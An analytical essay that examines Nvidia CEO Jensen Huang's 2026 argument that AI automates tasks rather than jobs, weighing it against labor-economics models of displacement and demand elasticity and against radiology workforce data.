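# Jensen Huang's January 2026 case that AI raises productivity and relieves labor shortages

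## What did Jensen Huang argue, and against what?

Jensen Huang is a co-founder and the chief executive of Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips. He briefly left the chief executive post in November 2026, and Nvidia announced that the board had reinstated him on the 23rd. Huang discussed jobs in an interview with Elad Gil and Sarah Guo, the technology investors who host the podcast No Priors. The episode, No Priors' *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Reasoning Models, Robotics, and Refuting the "AI Bubble" Narrative* (2026), came out on 8 January 2026, but the Christmas and Hanukkah greetings at the start place the recording in late 2025. The main discussion of jobs takes up about eleven of the episode's 76 minutes, and the rest covers chips, China, energy, robots and whether AI is a financial bubble.

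Huang was optimistic about what happens to employees as software and robots become able to do more of their work. He argued that AI raises labor productivity, or output per hour worked, that firms that get more done grow and hire, and that robots fill jobs for which there are too few people. No Priors summed this up as higher productivity "without necessarily taking away jobs". Huang was less careful to include the qualifier "necessarily" later in the year.

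### Five claims about work

Gil began by saying that past technology shifts changed which jobs were important but left more jobs overall. Huang agreed, then made his own case, which is divided here into five claims.

1. AI automates tasks, while the purpose of the job remains. A task is one activity within a job, such as reading a scan. The purpose, in Huang's use of the word, is the result that the job exists to deliver, such as diagnosing disease. Lawyers read and write contracts, but their purpose is to protect the client and resolve conflicts. Waiters take orders so that diners have a good experience. Huang himself spends most of the day typing. His main example was radiology, where the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had once forecast that AI would make the specialists unnecessary. AI has since spread through the whole field, Huang said, and the number of radiologists has grown.

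2. Organizations that become more productive grow, and then they hire. Radiologists who get through scans faster let the hospital treat more patients, so the hospital earns more and wants more radiologists. Huang told the same story about Nvidia, where every engineer uses Cursor, an AI coding tool, and where hiring has not slowed. Engineers put the time they save into exploring more ideas, the company grows and profits, and the profits pay for more exploring.

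3. Building the equipment for AI creates skilled jobs now. Huang contrasted AI with a program such as Excel, which engineers wrote once and shipped as a finished product. An AI model generates every token (the small unit of text or other data in which it works) afresh for each request, so it needs a great deal of computing whenever anyone uses it. That computing happens in data centers, which he calls "AI factories". The United States is therefore building chip plants, computer plants and data centers all at once, and they need construction workers, plumbers, electricians and network engineers. Huang was excited to hear that electricians' paychecks were doubling.

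4. Robots will cover labor shortages. A labor shortage exists when employers want more workers than are willing to work at the pay and conditions on offer. Huang said that a lack of factory workers already limits the economy, and that trucking is severely short of drivers because people want to stay in their own town with their families. Aging populations make the gap worse. He expects robots to fill it, using what the industry calls physical AI: AI that controls machines such as robots and driverless vehicles.

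5. The robots will need a vast repair industry. Cars need mechanics, and today's robotaxis need maintenance crews and depots. With a billion robots in the world, Huang said, looking after them would be the largest repair industry on the planet.

Some of the argument came from the hosts rather than Huang. Gil added accounting and nursing to the occupations with shortages. Guo added that there is unmet demand for health care, since nobody thinks it is as good as it could be, so people will want more of what doctors do if doctors become more productive. Huang said "exactly right" to both. Guo's point matters more because claim 2 depends on it.

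If each radiologist reads 25 percent more scans per hour, a hospital can read the same number of scans with 20 percent fewer hours of work. It then needs more radiologists only if the number of scans rises by more than 25 percent. Huang partly acknowledged this. He said productivity would shrink the economy if the world had a fixed number of problems and none left to discover, but he takes it as plain that this is not the case. He may well be right about the economy as a whole, even if he is wrong about a particular occupation.

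Huang presents the five claims together, but each could be true or false independently of the others. Electricians would earn more in any building boom, so their pay is not evidence of how AI affects radiologists. The repair industry depends on a billion robots that have not been built. Even if claim 1 is true, people could still lose their jobs, since a job's purpose can survive while far fewer people serve it. Huang also did not say where hospitals would find their additional staff in a country he describes as already short of workers.

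### God AI and the doomers

In a discussion of open-source models, which developers release for others to download and adapt, Guo described the opposing view that a single model will end up doing everything and that America should not give away something so valuable. Huang called that model "God AI". Insider Gaming's *Nvidia CEO Says AI "Doomer Narrative" Is "Hurtful" To The Industry* quotes his definition, an AI that understands human language, genomes, molecules, proteins and physics "all supremely well". PC Gamer's headline quotes him as saying "I guess someday we will have God AI", but he put the timescale at "biblical" or even "galactic" and said that no company believes it is close. He also complained that the idea is useless for policy, since a God AI could work around any policy. Whole industries, he argued, need ordinary AI next week and next year.

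This is a very high bar, so dismissing an AI that meets it does less to rebut forecasts of large job losses than it seems to. Those forecasts require only an AI that does office work about as well as office workers do, not one with supreme mastery of protein chemistry and physics. Such an AI is closer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. IANS's *AI will not wipe out jobs* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Huang himself expected AGI within a few years.

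Huang connected God AI to work only once, late in the interview, in response to some people's prediction that it will make specialized AI products for law or medicine obsolete. He said that technologists who talk this way about surgeons or accountants have never done those jobs, so they underestimate how complex the work is. In his view, technology often addresses a job's tasks but not its purpose.

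Gil described the opposing view on unemployment as "nobody" being able to work again. The best-known forecast, from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, was milder. He warned in May 2025 that half of all entry-level office jobs could be gone within one to five years, but he has since walked back that prediction, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks not jobs* (2026).

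Huang most sharply criticized "doomers", people who expect AI to end in catastrophe. He said very well-respected people had done a lot of damage with end-of-the-world stories, and he called such talk "extremely hurtful", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang claims that 'god AI' is a myth*. Gil asked whether executives who take these scenarios to governments want regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established companies from new competitors. Huang said he could not guess what they had in mind, but then called their intentions "deeply conflicted".

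Huang also said that when 90 percent of the messages about AI are about doom, people get scared and don't make the investments that would make it safer and more useful. He argued that safety begins with performance. A car is safe first of all because it works as advertised, and making it do so took a lot of technology. By the same reasoning, he argued, investment in AI in 2025 made it safer, because models now reason better and check more of their answers against outside sources.

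His own evidence counts against his worry about frightened investors. In the same interview, he called the demand for computing "insane" and said that every startup and every university researcher was desperate for more. Later that month, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland, he said that 2025 had been one of the biggest years on record for venture capital and that most of the money had gone to AI companies, according to Nvidia's *'Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History'*. Frightened investors would not have behaved like this. The worry makes more sense for users, and Huang shifted his focus to them in July, when he told Axios that scaring workers and companies away from using AI was the greater danger.

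### What he conceded

Huang's most important concession was that AI might replace some programmers. He said a software engineer's purpose is to solve known problems and find new ones, and coding is one task among several. But if a programmer's whole purpose is to code what someone else has decided to build, he said, then "maybe you're gonna get replaced by the AI." He added that none of Nvidia's engineers are in that position.

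This exposes a weakness in the distinction. Huang gave no way to tell in advance which jobs have a purpose beyond their tasks. Without an independent test, one can always say that a job that survived had a deeper purpose and that a job that disappeared was only a bundle of tasks. Claim 1 could then never turn out wrong.

Huang gave a second example that, on its face, shows machines replacing highly skilled people, though he raised it while listing Nvidia's fast-growing markets and did not present it as a concession. In quantitative trading, specialized mathematicians known as quants used to work out which features of the data predict prices. Huang said AI now does this, and "instead of having quants, you need a lot of supercomputers."

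He was also fairer to his critics than the headlines suggest. As TechSpot noted, he thought it "too simplistic" to dismiss either camp. He said that doomers make many sensible points, but he objected to the balance between the two. In remarks to *TIME*, which Fore reported in *The job market is broken* (2026), he went further than he had on the podcast. He said that some jobs will disappear, as in every industrial revolution, and that people who do not use AI will lose their jobs to people who do.

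### The case as he restated it during 2026

Huang repeated the argument all year, and it changed a little each time. On 6 January, after the recording but two days before the podcast came out, he met about 200 journalists and analysts at CES, the consumer electronics show in Las Vegas, and called robots "AI immigrants". According to Malay Mail's *Nvidia CEO praises robots as 'AI immigrants'* (2026), he said the world was short of workers by "tens of millions" and that robots would create jobs because a growing economy hires more people. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says robots could be 'AI immigrants'* has a fuller quotation, in which the robots do work "that maybe we decided not to do anymore". That phrase introduces a cause other than aging, which is that people turn down the jobs on offer. Better pay would help much more with that problem than with a lack of working-age people.

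At Davos, Huang used the example of nursing, which Gil had used on the podcast. He said nurses spend nearly half their time on charts and documentation, so AI that writes the notes lets hospitals do better, and then "they hire more nurses." In this example, software rather than a robot relieves the shortage by making existing nurses more productive.

In March he described Nvidia in ten years as 75,000 people working alongside 7.5 million AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction (Angelo, *Jensen Huang just painted the most bold image of AI's future*, 2026). By May he was arguing that the warnings could themselves cause shortages of critical workers (Ma, *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'*, 2026).

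Huang then began to hedge less. "People talk about AI reducing jobs—complete nonsense," he said on stage in Taipei on 1 June. He argued, according to PC Gamer's *'People talk about AI reducing jobs, complete nonsense'* (2026), that the world's 30 million software developers earn about $3 trillion a year, or $100,000 each, and that if AI lets them produce $9 trillion worth of work, companies will want more of them. The magazine could not tell where the numbers came from. In July he told Axios that both human extinction and the loss of half of American jobs were "complete nonsense". But in the same interview he granted that call-center work was "very likely to be highly automated", according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang calls the AI jobs panic 'complete nonsense'*.

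Huang made his best case later that month, at an event for startup founders. He called the story that AI destroys jobs "exactly backwards", but he also said that AI "doesn't necessarily eliminate jobs", because hospitals have a backlog of patients and software companies have a backlog of ideas. Guo's unmet demand is now central to Huang's own argument. This also makes the argument easier to test, because one can look for a backlog in each occupation. In September he returned to the building boom, which he expected to create "hundreds of thousands" of jobs, many of them for people who like to work with their hands, according to Fore's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AI will create 'hundreds of thousands'* (2026).

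### His commercial interest

Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips that AI companies use. Its data-center business took in $75.2 billion in a single quarter in the first half of 2026, PC Gamer reports. Its customers include Anthropic and OpenAI, whose leaders have issued some of the warnings he objects to. On the podcast he dismissed other chief executives as "advocating for themselves". He was doing the same, and his hosts also have a financial interest because they invest in AI companies.

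What Huang tells business audiences fits awkwardly with what he says about jobs. At CES in January 2025, a year before the podcast, he called AI agents "the new digital workforce" and a multi-trillion-dollar opportunity, as Seipel reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI agents are 'a multi-trillion-dollar opportunity'* (2025). That October he told the trading firm Citadel Securities that digital nurses, accountants and lawyers could be a market worth trillions, according to Fortune (2025). The trillions employers would spend on digital staff have to come from either wages they no longer pay or new output, and his case about jobs depends on most of the money coming from new output.

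Huang's commercial interest in AI doesn't make him wrong, and his claims about the number of radiologists, electricians' wages and unfilled vacancies can be checked against data that other people collect. But his interest is a reason to distrust his choice of examples. He talks at length about radiologists and software engineers, but discusses call-center workers only when an interviewer presses him, so a fair check has to include the occupations he avoids bringing up.

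## When AI takes over tasks, what decides whether the job survives?

Labor economists were breaking jobs down into tasks some twenty years before Huang did so on a podcast, and their models show what must be true for his conclusion to follow. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) presents one of the best-known of these models, which does not treat a job's purpose separately from its tasks. In this model, a job survives if employers still want to pay people for the tasks that machines have not taken over, and the number of people they want depends largely on customer demand.

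### The task-based model

Making a product takes several tasks, and for each one the employer uses people or machines, whichever is cheaper. When automation moves a task from people to machines, the employer needs fewer people for the same output, and wages make up a smaller share of the income from the product. Economists call this fall in the demand for labor the displacement effect.

The machine also makes the product cheaper to produce. If the employer passes the saving on, customers buy more, and the employer needs more people for the tasks that machines still can't do. Customers may also spend what they save on something else, which creates work in other industries. This rise in demand for labor is called the productivity effect, and Huang makes a confident version of the same argument when he claims that productive organizations grow and hire.

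The model also allows for new tasks that people do better than machines. The work of Huang's robot mechanics would be an example. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the resulting rise in labor demand the reinstatement effect. New work can also pay a premium because it tends to need expertise that few people have yet, according to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*. The factories that the United States built during the Second World War seem to have moved local workers into better-paid, more expert work.

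These effects need not cancel out. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that American employment grew more slowly in the three decades before 2019 because displacement sped up, especially in manufacturing, while new tasks added less work and productivity grew more slowly. The finding about productivity supports Huang's case. In this model, workers are worse off when machines displace them without improving productivity much, so he is right to want large gains.

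### How a price cut affects employment

An example shows how the displacement and productivity effects compete. Suppose labor is a product's only cost and the price is proportional to that cost. If AI takes over a share s of the labor for free, each unit needs only 1 − s times as much labor, and the price falls to 1 − s times its old level.

How much more people buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. If e stays constant, sales grow to (1 − s)^(−e) times their old level. Employment is the labor in each unit times the number of units, so it becomes (1 − s)^(1 − e) times its old level.

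The table shows what happens when AI takes over 30 percent of the labor, with everything at 100 beforehand.

| Price elasticity | Price | Sales | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 100 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 120 | 84 |
| 1 | 70 | 143 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 70 | 171 | 120 |

Since labor is the only cost, everything customers spend ends up as wages. If the wage stays the same, employment rises only when customers spend more in total after the price falls, which requires an elasticity above 1.

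Huang said on No Priors that productivity would shrink an economy whose problems were "already specified." A fixed list of problems means that the elasticity of demand is zero, because people want the same amount done at any price. The same output then takes less work, so employment falls by the full 30 percent, although the economy does not strictly shrink.

Huang is surely right that the elasticity is above zero for most things, but an occupation grows only if it is above one. With an elasticity of 0.5, there can be plenty of unsolved problems and customers can pay to have 20 percent more of them solved, while about one job in six still disappears.

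### Where the formula fails

If AI costs 90 percent as much as the labor it replaces, the cost of the product falls by only 3 percent. At an elasticity of 1.5, employment then drops by 27 percent, whereas it would rise by 20 percent if the AI were free. Automation displaces just as many people in both cases, but when it saves little money, the price barely falls and customers have little reason to buy more.

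Firms may also keep the saving as profit. A company with weak competitors can leave its price unchanged. Its sales then stay the same and employment falls by 30 percent, whatever the elasticity. If it passes on half the saving, employment still falls by about 11 percent at an elasticity of 1.5. Putting the profit back into growth, as Huang says Nvidia does, makes sense for a company whose customers want more than it can supply, but a company whose market isn't growing may pay the profit to its shareholders instead.

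Elasticity also doesn't stay constant as prices fall. If AI took over 99 percent of the labor in a product with an elasticity of 1.5, the formula would give ten times as many jobs, but only if sales grew a thousandfold, and few products have room for that much growth. At 100 percent the formula fails, because a product that needs no labor employs nobody, however much of it people buy.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019), Boston University economist James Bessen traced the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census up to 2010 and found that such complete automation was very rare. Elevator operators were the only occupation whose disappearance he attributed largely to automation. He expected AI to keep automating parts of jobs for another ten or twenty years, because the AI of the time could not do so many of the things that people do. That reason is weaker now that AI has improved enormously,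 and models of full automation need separate treatment.

The formula also leaves out product improvements, which help Huang's case. New technology can make a product better as well as cheaper, and Bessen notes that higher quality, customization and faster delivery all increase demand. Customers might then buy more even if the price doesn't fall.

### What happened in cotton

Bessen's history of American textiles shows that employment can grow during automation if demand rises faster than output per hour. The power loom reached US textile factories in 1814, and over the nineteenth century output per hour in cotton textiles rose almost thirtyfold. That could have eliminated most of the jobs, but Americans bought a hundred times as much cotton cloth, so the industry needed roughly three times as much labor. A larger and richer population accounted for part of the increase in demand, and much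 cheaper cloth accounted for a lot of the rest.

Productivity in the broadwoven textile industry kept rising in the twentieth century, but employment collapsed, from more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011. Imports took some of those jobs, especially from the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline in manufacturing jobs since the 1950s to technology and changing demand. By his estimate, which he calls very rough, the price elasticity of demand for cotton cloth was 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995. A 30 percent saving in labor would raise employment by about 50 percent at the 1810 elasticity but cut it by almost 30 percent at the 1995 elasticity.

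The reason is that people put cloth to many uses, some more valuable than others. A first set of clothes is worth buying even at a high price, while curtains are worth it only when cloth is cheap. Suppose a customer would take ten yards if cloth were free, and values those yards at amounts spread evenly between nothing and $10. At $8 a yard, the customer buys two yards and spends $16. At $5, the customer buys five and spends $25, but at $2 buys eight and spends $16 again. Employment follows total spending, so it rises and then falls as improving technology lowers the price. Bessen proves that several common distributions of values lead to the same turning point. He also estimates that the elasticity of demand fell from 3.49 to 0.16 in steel between 1860 and 1982, and from 6.77 to 0.15 in cars between 1910 and 2007.

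Huang's backlogs are good evidence that a productivity gain won't eliminate jobs right away, because a hospital with a waiting list can treat more patients without cutting its prices. But each gain also reduces the unmet demand. Bessen warned that if AI rapidly made financial or health services cheaper or better, demand for them would become less elastic and employment could start to fall, as it did in textiles. That decline took more than a century to begin in cotton, but there is no reason to assume it would take as long in an industry built on software.

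Other industries can grow while this happens, and Bessen does not predict mass unemployment. But he says in *Automation and Jobs* (2019) that workers may have to make "disruptive transitions" to new industries that need different skills.

### Tasks that depend on one another

So far we have counted every hour of work the same, whatever the worker does in it. But in most jobs, doing one task badly spoils the rest. For example, a cook can ruin a dinner by getting one step of the recipe wrong.

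*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models such jobs and gives Huang's distinction its best theoretical support. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, the quality of the product is the quality of each of the worker's tasks multiplied together, so doing one task very badly ruins the whole product. When a machine takes over a task, the worker spends the freed time on the remaining tasks.

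*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, from the Substack newsletter aleximas, models a job with n tasks. The worker divides the day equally among them, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it. If AI takes over k of the tasks and does each of them θ times as well as the worker did, output is multiplied by θ^k × (n/(n − k))^(n − k).

Suppose a job has four tasks and an AI takes over one of them, doing it exactly as well as the worker did (θ = 1). The worker then has a third more time for each of the other three, and output rises to (4/3)^3, or about 2.4 times its old level. Output would rise even if the AI did its task less than half as well as the worker. The newsletter calls this the focus effect. The worker is now more valuable to the employer, and pay typically rises.

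The size of the gain depends on the generous assumption that quality rises in proportion to time spent, which it rarely does. A doctor who spends twice as long with a patient doesn't make a diagnosis that is twice as good. Still, the direction seems right for many jobs, and it is a reason not to read too much into measures of AI exposure, which estimate what share of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up. An exposure of 80 percent doesn't mean that 80 percent of the job is about to vanish, though people often read it that way. Gans and Goldfarb argue that these measures add up tasks as if they were independent, and so overstate displacement when the tasks depend on one another.

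The focus effect makes each worker more productive, but it does not create demand for the extra output, so the number of workers an employer wants still depends on elasticity. The effect also ends when no tasks are left to focus on, which makes jobs with few tasks the most vulnerable. In the newsletter's example, a firm could spend $10 million to automate a task. This saves only some of a worker's time if 19 other tasks still need a person, but it saves the whole salary if the task is the last one, so the firm has a much stronger reason to automate the last task. The newsletter's main concern is long-haul trucking, where most of the job is driving. Huang, however, used trucking as an example of a labor shortage that robots will relieve.

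A reader of the newsletter pointed out an unpleasant implication for people in more varied jobs: "you will be more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not." If that is right, rising pay and steady hiring in the early years of AI would be weak evidence of what happens after AI takes over the last few tasks.

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) found in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that the steps AI carries out tend to be consecutive, and that AI is more likely to do a step when it already does the one next to it. AI does less in jobs where the steps suited to it are scattered among steps that are not. Two jobs with the same exposure to AI can therefore differ a lot in how much of the work AI takes over.

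Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, doubts that a list of tasks can capture a job. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he asks whether you could divide your own job into well-defined tasks and automate all of it by automating each one. He suspects that most people would say no, and that the idea seems plausible only for jobs we don't understand well. This is close to Huang's complaint about technologists who have never worked as surgeons or accountants. Narayanan gives a fair reason not to trust exposure scores, but he doesn't estimate how many people an employer will need for the work that a task list leaves out.

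### Whether the expert tasks go or stay

Employment and pay can also move in opposite directions. *Expertise* (2025), by MIT economists Autor and Thompson, compares accounting clerks with stock and inventory clerks. Both groups did a lot of routine work in 1980, and computers took over much of it. Based only on the number of tasks automated, we would expect similar results for both.

However, automation left the two jobs with quite different tasks. Computers took over the simpler bookkeeping from accounting clerks and left them with problems that need training to solve. For inventory clerks, computers took over the harder work, such as checking stock against specifications and working out prices, and left the counting and shelving. Autor and Thompson assume that a worker must be able to do all of a job's remaining tasks. Fewer people therefore qualified to be accounting clerks after automation,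 and many more qualified to be inventory clerks.

| | 1980 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks employed | 1.62 million | 1.11 million |
| Their hourly pay, adjusted for inflation | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks employed | 0.54 million | 1.48 million |
| Their hourly pay, adjusted for inflation | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations. They compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks had disappeared, and estimated how much expertise each task required from how rare and specialized the words in its description were. In occupations where automation removed the simpler tasks, pay rose and employment fell relative to other occupations, and the opposite happened where it removed the expert tasks.

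Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible explanation for the accounting clerks. Businesses may have had all the bookkeeping they wanted, as with cotton cloth, and so needed fewer clerks. Autor and Thompson's model rules this out by assuming an elasticity above one. The inventory clerks are harder to explain by demand alone. If employers had simply wanted more of them, their pay should have risen, but it fell by 13 percent.

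In Huang's usual account, AI takes over chores, such as nurses' paperwork and his own typing, and leaves the work that needs judgment. In Autor and Thompson's data, that kind of automation went with better pay but fewer jobs. Where machines took over the difficult part, employment grew but the work paid less. Huang promises more hiring and welcomes rising paychecks, but this evidence suggests that an occupation will often get one without the other. A large enough rise in demand could still increase both employment and pay.

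Huang's radiologist example is different because reading scans takes years of training and is hardly a chore. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, expect AI both to make some elite occupations harder to enter and to open others to people with less training.

### The lawyer and the waiter

The distinction between task and purpose shows that a job can outlive its current tasks. It can't show that employment or pay will hold up, because a job's purpose doesn't determine how much more customers will buy, who keeps the savings or how many people can do the remaining work. A purpose can also outlive the job. The purpose of telegraph operators was to send messages quickly over long distances, which people want more than ever but can now do without them.

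Huang's example of the lawyer supports his argument fairly well. If AI reads and writes the contracts, someone still has to advise clients on which risks to accept, negotiate with the other side and take responsibility for the result. Whether that work employs as many lawyers depends on the client. Tenants and small businesses that now sign contracts without advice might pay for it if it cost a third as much, and their demand could grow as demand for cotton did in 1810. A large company needs contracts for the deals it makes, and cheaper contracts won't lead it to make many more. If its law firm keeps charging the same fee, the company won't save anything. Lawsuits may be an exception, because when one side's lawyers can search more documents and raise more arguments, the other side's lawyers have more to answer.

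The limited history is encouraging. By the time Bessen wrote, software that searches documents for evidence in lawsuits had become a booming business, and the number of paralegals had grown along with it. This doesn't prove that the software created the jobs.

AI would not affect all lawyers in the same way, either. A senior partner who hands contract review to AI has more time for advice that clients pay a lot for. A new lawyer may spend most of the week on contract review and learn the trade by doing it. Although the profession has the same purpose for both, only the new lawyer has to worry about being hired if AI takes over that work.

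The waiter is a weaker case. Huang expects waiters to reshape their jobs around the diners' experience, even if AI both takes the order and delivers the food. Some restaurants would surely use the freed time this way, and diners who care about service might pay for it. But a restaurant also has to pay for food, rent and a kitchen. Suppose waiters account for a fifth of its costs and AI takes over 30 percent of their work for free. The price of a meal then falls by 6 percent. Even at an elasticity of 1.5, the restaurant sells about 10 percent more meals and needs 23 percent fewer waiters. It would need an elasticity of nearly 6 to keep them all.

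The owner also has a say in what the job is for. At an expensive restaurant it may well be the experience, but at a lunch counter many customers just want lunch. And the part of the work that Huang expects to remain may not pay any better. Autor and Thompson give greeting customers as an example of a task that almost anyone can do without training. The few waiters who are so good with people that diners come back for them could do well, but for the rest, Huang's version of the job would be open to almost anyone.

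## Why are there more radiologists, and was AI the cause?

Huang's claims about lawyers and waiters are still mostly predictions, but AI has been moving into radiology for about ten years, so its effects there can be checked. Healthcare Economist's *With AI, why do we still have radiologists?* (2026) quotes Huang telling the podcaster Lex Fridman it was "so obvious" that faster reading of scans would lead hospitals to need more radiologists. Radiology supports his argument only if AI is widely used there, the number of radiologists has grown, and AI caused that growth.

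### What Hinton predicted

At a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down.

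The economist Joshua Gans, co-author of *O-Ring Automation*, was in the room when Hinton spoke. Two other leading AI researchers on stage with Hinton did not object. Gans separates Hinton's prediction, that AI would take over diagnosis from images, from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice also depended on what else radiologists do and how hospitals work, which he knew much less about.

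In May 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most images together, making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient", according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. That is close to Huang's view, but it leaves open how many radiologists hospitals will need.

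### How much radiologists use AI

Huang said on No Priors that "100% of radiology applications are now AI powered". That may be roughly right if he meant that radiology software now usually includes some AI, but it is far off if he meant that all radiologists use it. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, cites a 2024 estimate that 48 percent of radiologists used AI at all. AuntMinnie's 2026 opinion article *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* still puts the American figure at roughly half. In a 2025 survey that Mousa cites, only 19 percent of respondents who had begun piloting or deploying AI in radiology reported a high degree of success.

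Radiologists use AI to decide which scans to look at first, improve image quality and help summarize reports, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. The diagnostic models are narrower than Huang's description suggests. Most look for a single finding in one type of image, Mousa writes, and about 60 percent are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of American scans. A model's performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a new hospital. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

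Many radiologists were annoyed when Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in February 2026 that the most technical part of their job had gone away. Ben White, a radiologist in Dallas, replied that it "hasn't meaningfully changed" and said that Huang had also made misleading comments (Radiology Business, *Radiologists criticize Anthropic CEO’s recent comments about the specialty*). Radiologists have an interest in saying that their work is hard to automate. But Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's center for AI in medical imaging, also says that detection and triage software can slow radiologists down, because they have to check which of its detections are real (Imaging Technology News, *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?*, 2026).

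Doctors can adopt a tool widely without getting much from it, as they did with an earlier generation of software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved computer-aided diagnosis for mammograms in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older Americans, soon paid radiologists $7 extra for each screening mammogram they read with it. By 2010 they were using it on about 74 percent of mammograms. Yet researchers who studied 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that clinics with the software did 20 percent more biopsies without finding more cancer. Medicare stopped paying extra in 2018.

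Some newer tools do seem to save time. Jeff Chang, co-founder of Rad AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the company's software saves radiologists close to an hour per shift by drafting the conclusions of their reports. This is the company's estimate for its own product, but automating a chore could plausibly save that much time.

### The growth came too early

Huang is right that the number of radiologists has grown. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* reports that a Yale team counted 34,328 practicing radiologists in the United States in 2010 and 38,306 in 2022, an increase of 12 percent. But the population also grew, so the number per 100,000 people rose only from 11.1 to 11.5. Ajay Malhotra, who led the study, said that "almost none of that growth has reached patients."

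The dates are a bigger problem for Huang. The count stops in 2022, two years before the estimate that about half of radiologists used AI. A doctor needs about five years of training after medical school to become a radiologist, so those who finished in 2022 had started by about 2017, when hospitals were hardly using this kind of AI. A radiologist who had heard Huang cite the growth on another podcast made this objection in a Diagnostic Imaging column, *Sifting Through AI Predictions, Guesses, Hopes and Fears* (2025). The radiologist attributed the growth to extra training places and saw no reason to credit AI.

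The projections of future growth don't support Huang's case either. In *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055*, Christensen, Parikh and colleagues (2025) projected that the number of radiologists would rise from 37,482 in 2023 to 47,119 in 2055, or by 25.7 percent, if the number of training places stays the same, and to 52,591, or by 40.3 percent, if training places keep growing. They calculated this by adding the doctors they expected to enter the profession and subtracting those they expected to leave. They didn't estimate how many radiologists hospitals will want once AI can do more, so the projections are not a forecast that AI won't replace radiologists.

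Some radiology departments have grown much faster. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has increased its radiology staff by 55 percent since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Huang's account could be true of such a hospital. But the national total grows by about 1 percent a year, so hospitals can't all expand this fast, and one that does is probably hiring people whom other hospitals also wanted.

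### Why hospitals are short of radiologists

The number of radiologists is a poor measure of how many hospitals want, because training places limit the supply. *AI solutions to the radiology workforce shortage* explains that in 1997 Congress capped Medicare-funded residencies (training posts for new doctors) at the 1996 level. Hospitals have had to pay for extra places some other way. They still increased radiology places by 33 percent between 2010 and 2025, and offered a record 1,478 in 2026, according to Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026).

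More radiologists are also leaving. The American College of Radiology reports that the share who leave each year rose from 1.1 percent in 2014 to 2.5 percent in 2022. Most of that increase came before the pandemic.

If AI were increasing hospitals' demand for radiologists, we would expect to see it first in vacancies and pay. Both are high. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports 7,469 open job postings in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days, and average pay of $571,000 in 2025, up 9 percent in a year. The longer-term rise in pay is less dramatic. Mousa reports that average income rose a little over 48 percent between 2015 and 2025, but consumer prices rose by about a third over the same decade.

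These figures show that demand is growing faster than supply, but not why. Radiologists' caseloads grew by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes the growth partly to AI making scans cheaper and faster, and partly to an aging population and wider insurance coverage. Aging may matter less than people think. Radiology Business' *Radiologist shortage will persist into 2055 without counteraction* describes a projection in which the use of most kinds of scan rises by 17 to 27 percent by 2055. Population growth accounts for 73 to 88 percent of the increase and aging for the rest.

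That projection assumes that people of a given age keep getting scans at the 2022 rate, but in the past doctors have ordered more whenever scans became easier to get. This history is the best support for Huang's mechanism. In the early 2000s hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27 percent for ordinary X-rays and 98 percent for CT scans within a year, Mousa writes. The typical time to report an emergency patient's X-ray fell from 76 hours to 38. Doctors responded by ordering more scans, and hospitals didn't lay off radiologists. Whole-body CT scans, once reserved for exceptional injuries, became common, and the number of scans per insured American rose by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008.

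Better scanners also contributed to that increase, so digital images don't account for all of it. Still, faster reading clearly can create a lot of new work. Huang wrongly assumes that AI has already had the same effect on radiology as the switch from film to digital images. More scans also don't always mean better diagnosis, and the American College of Radiology calls inappropriate imaging "pervasive".

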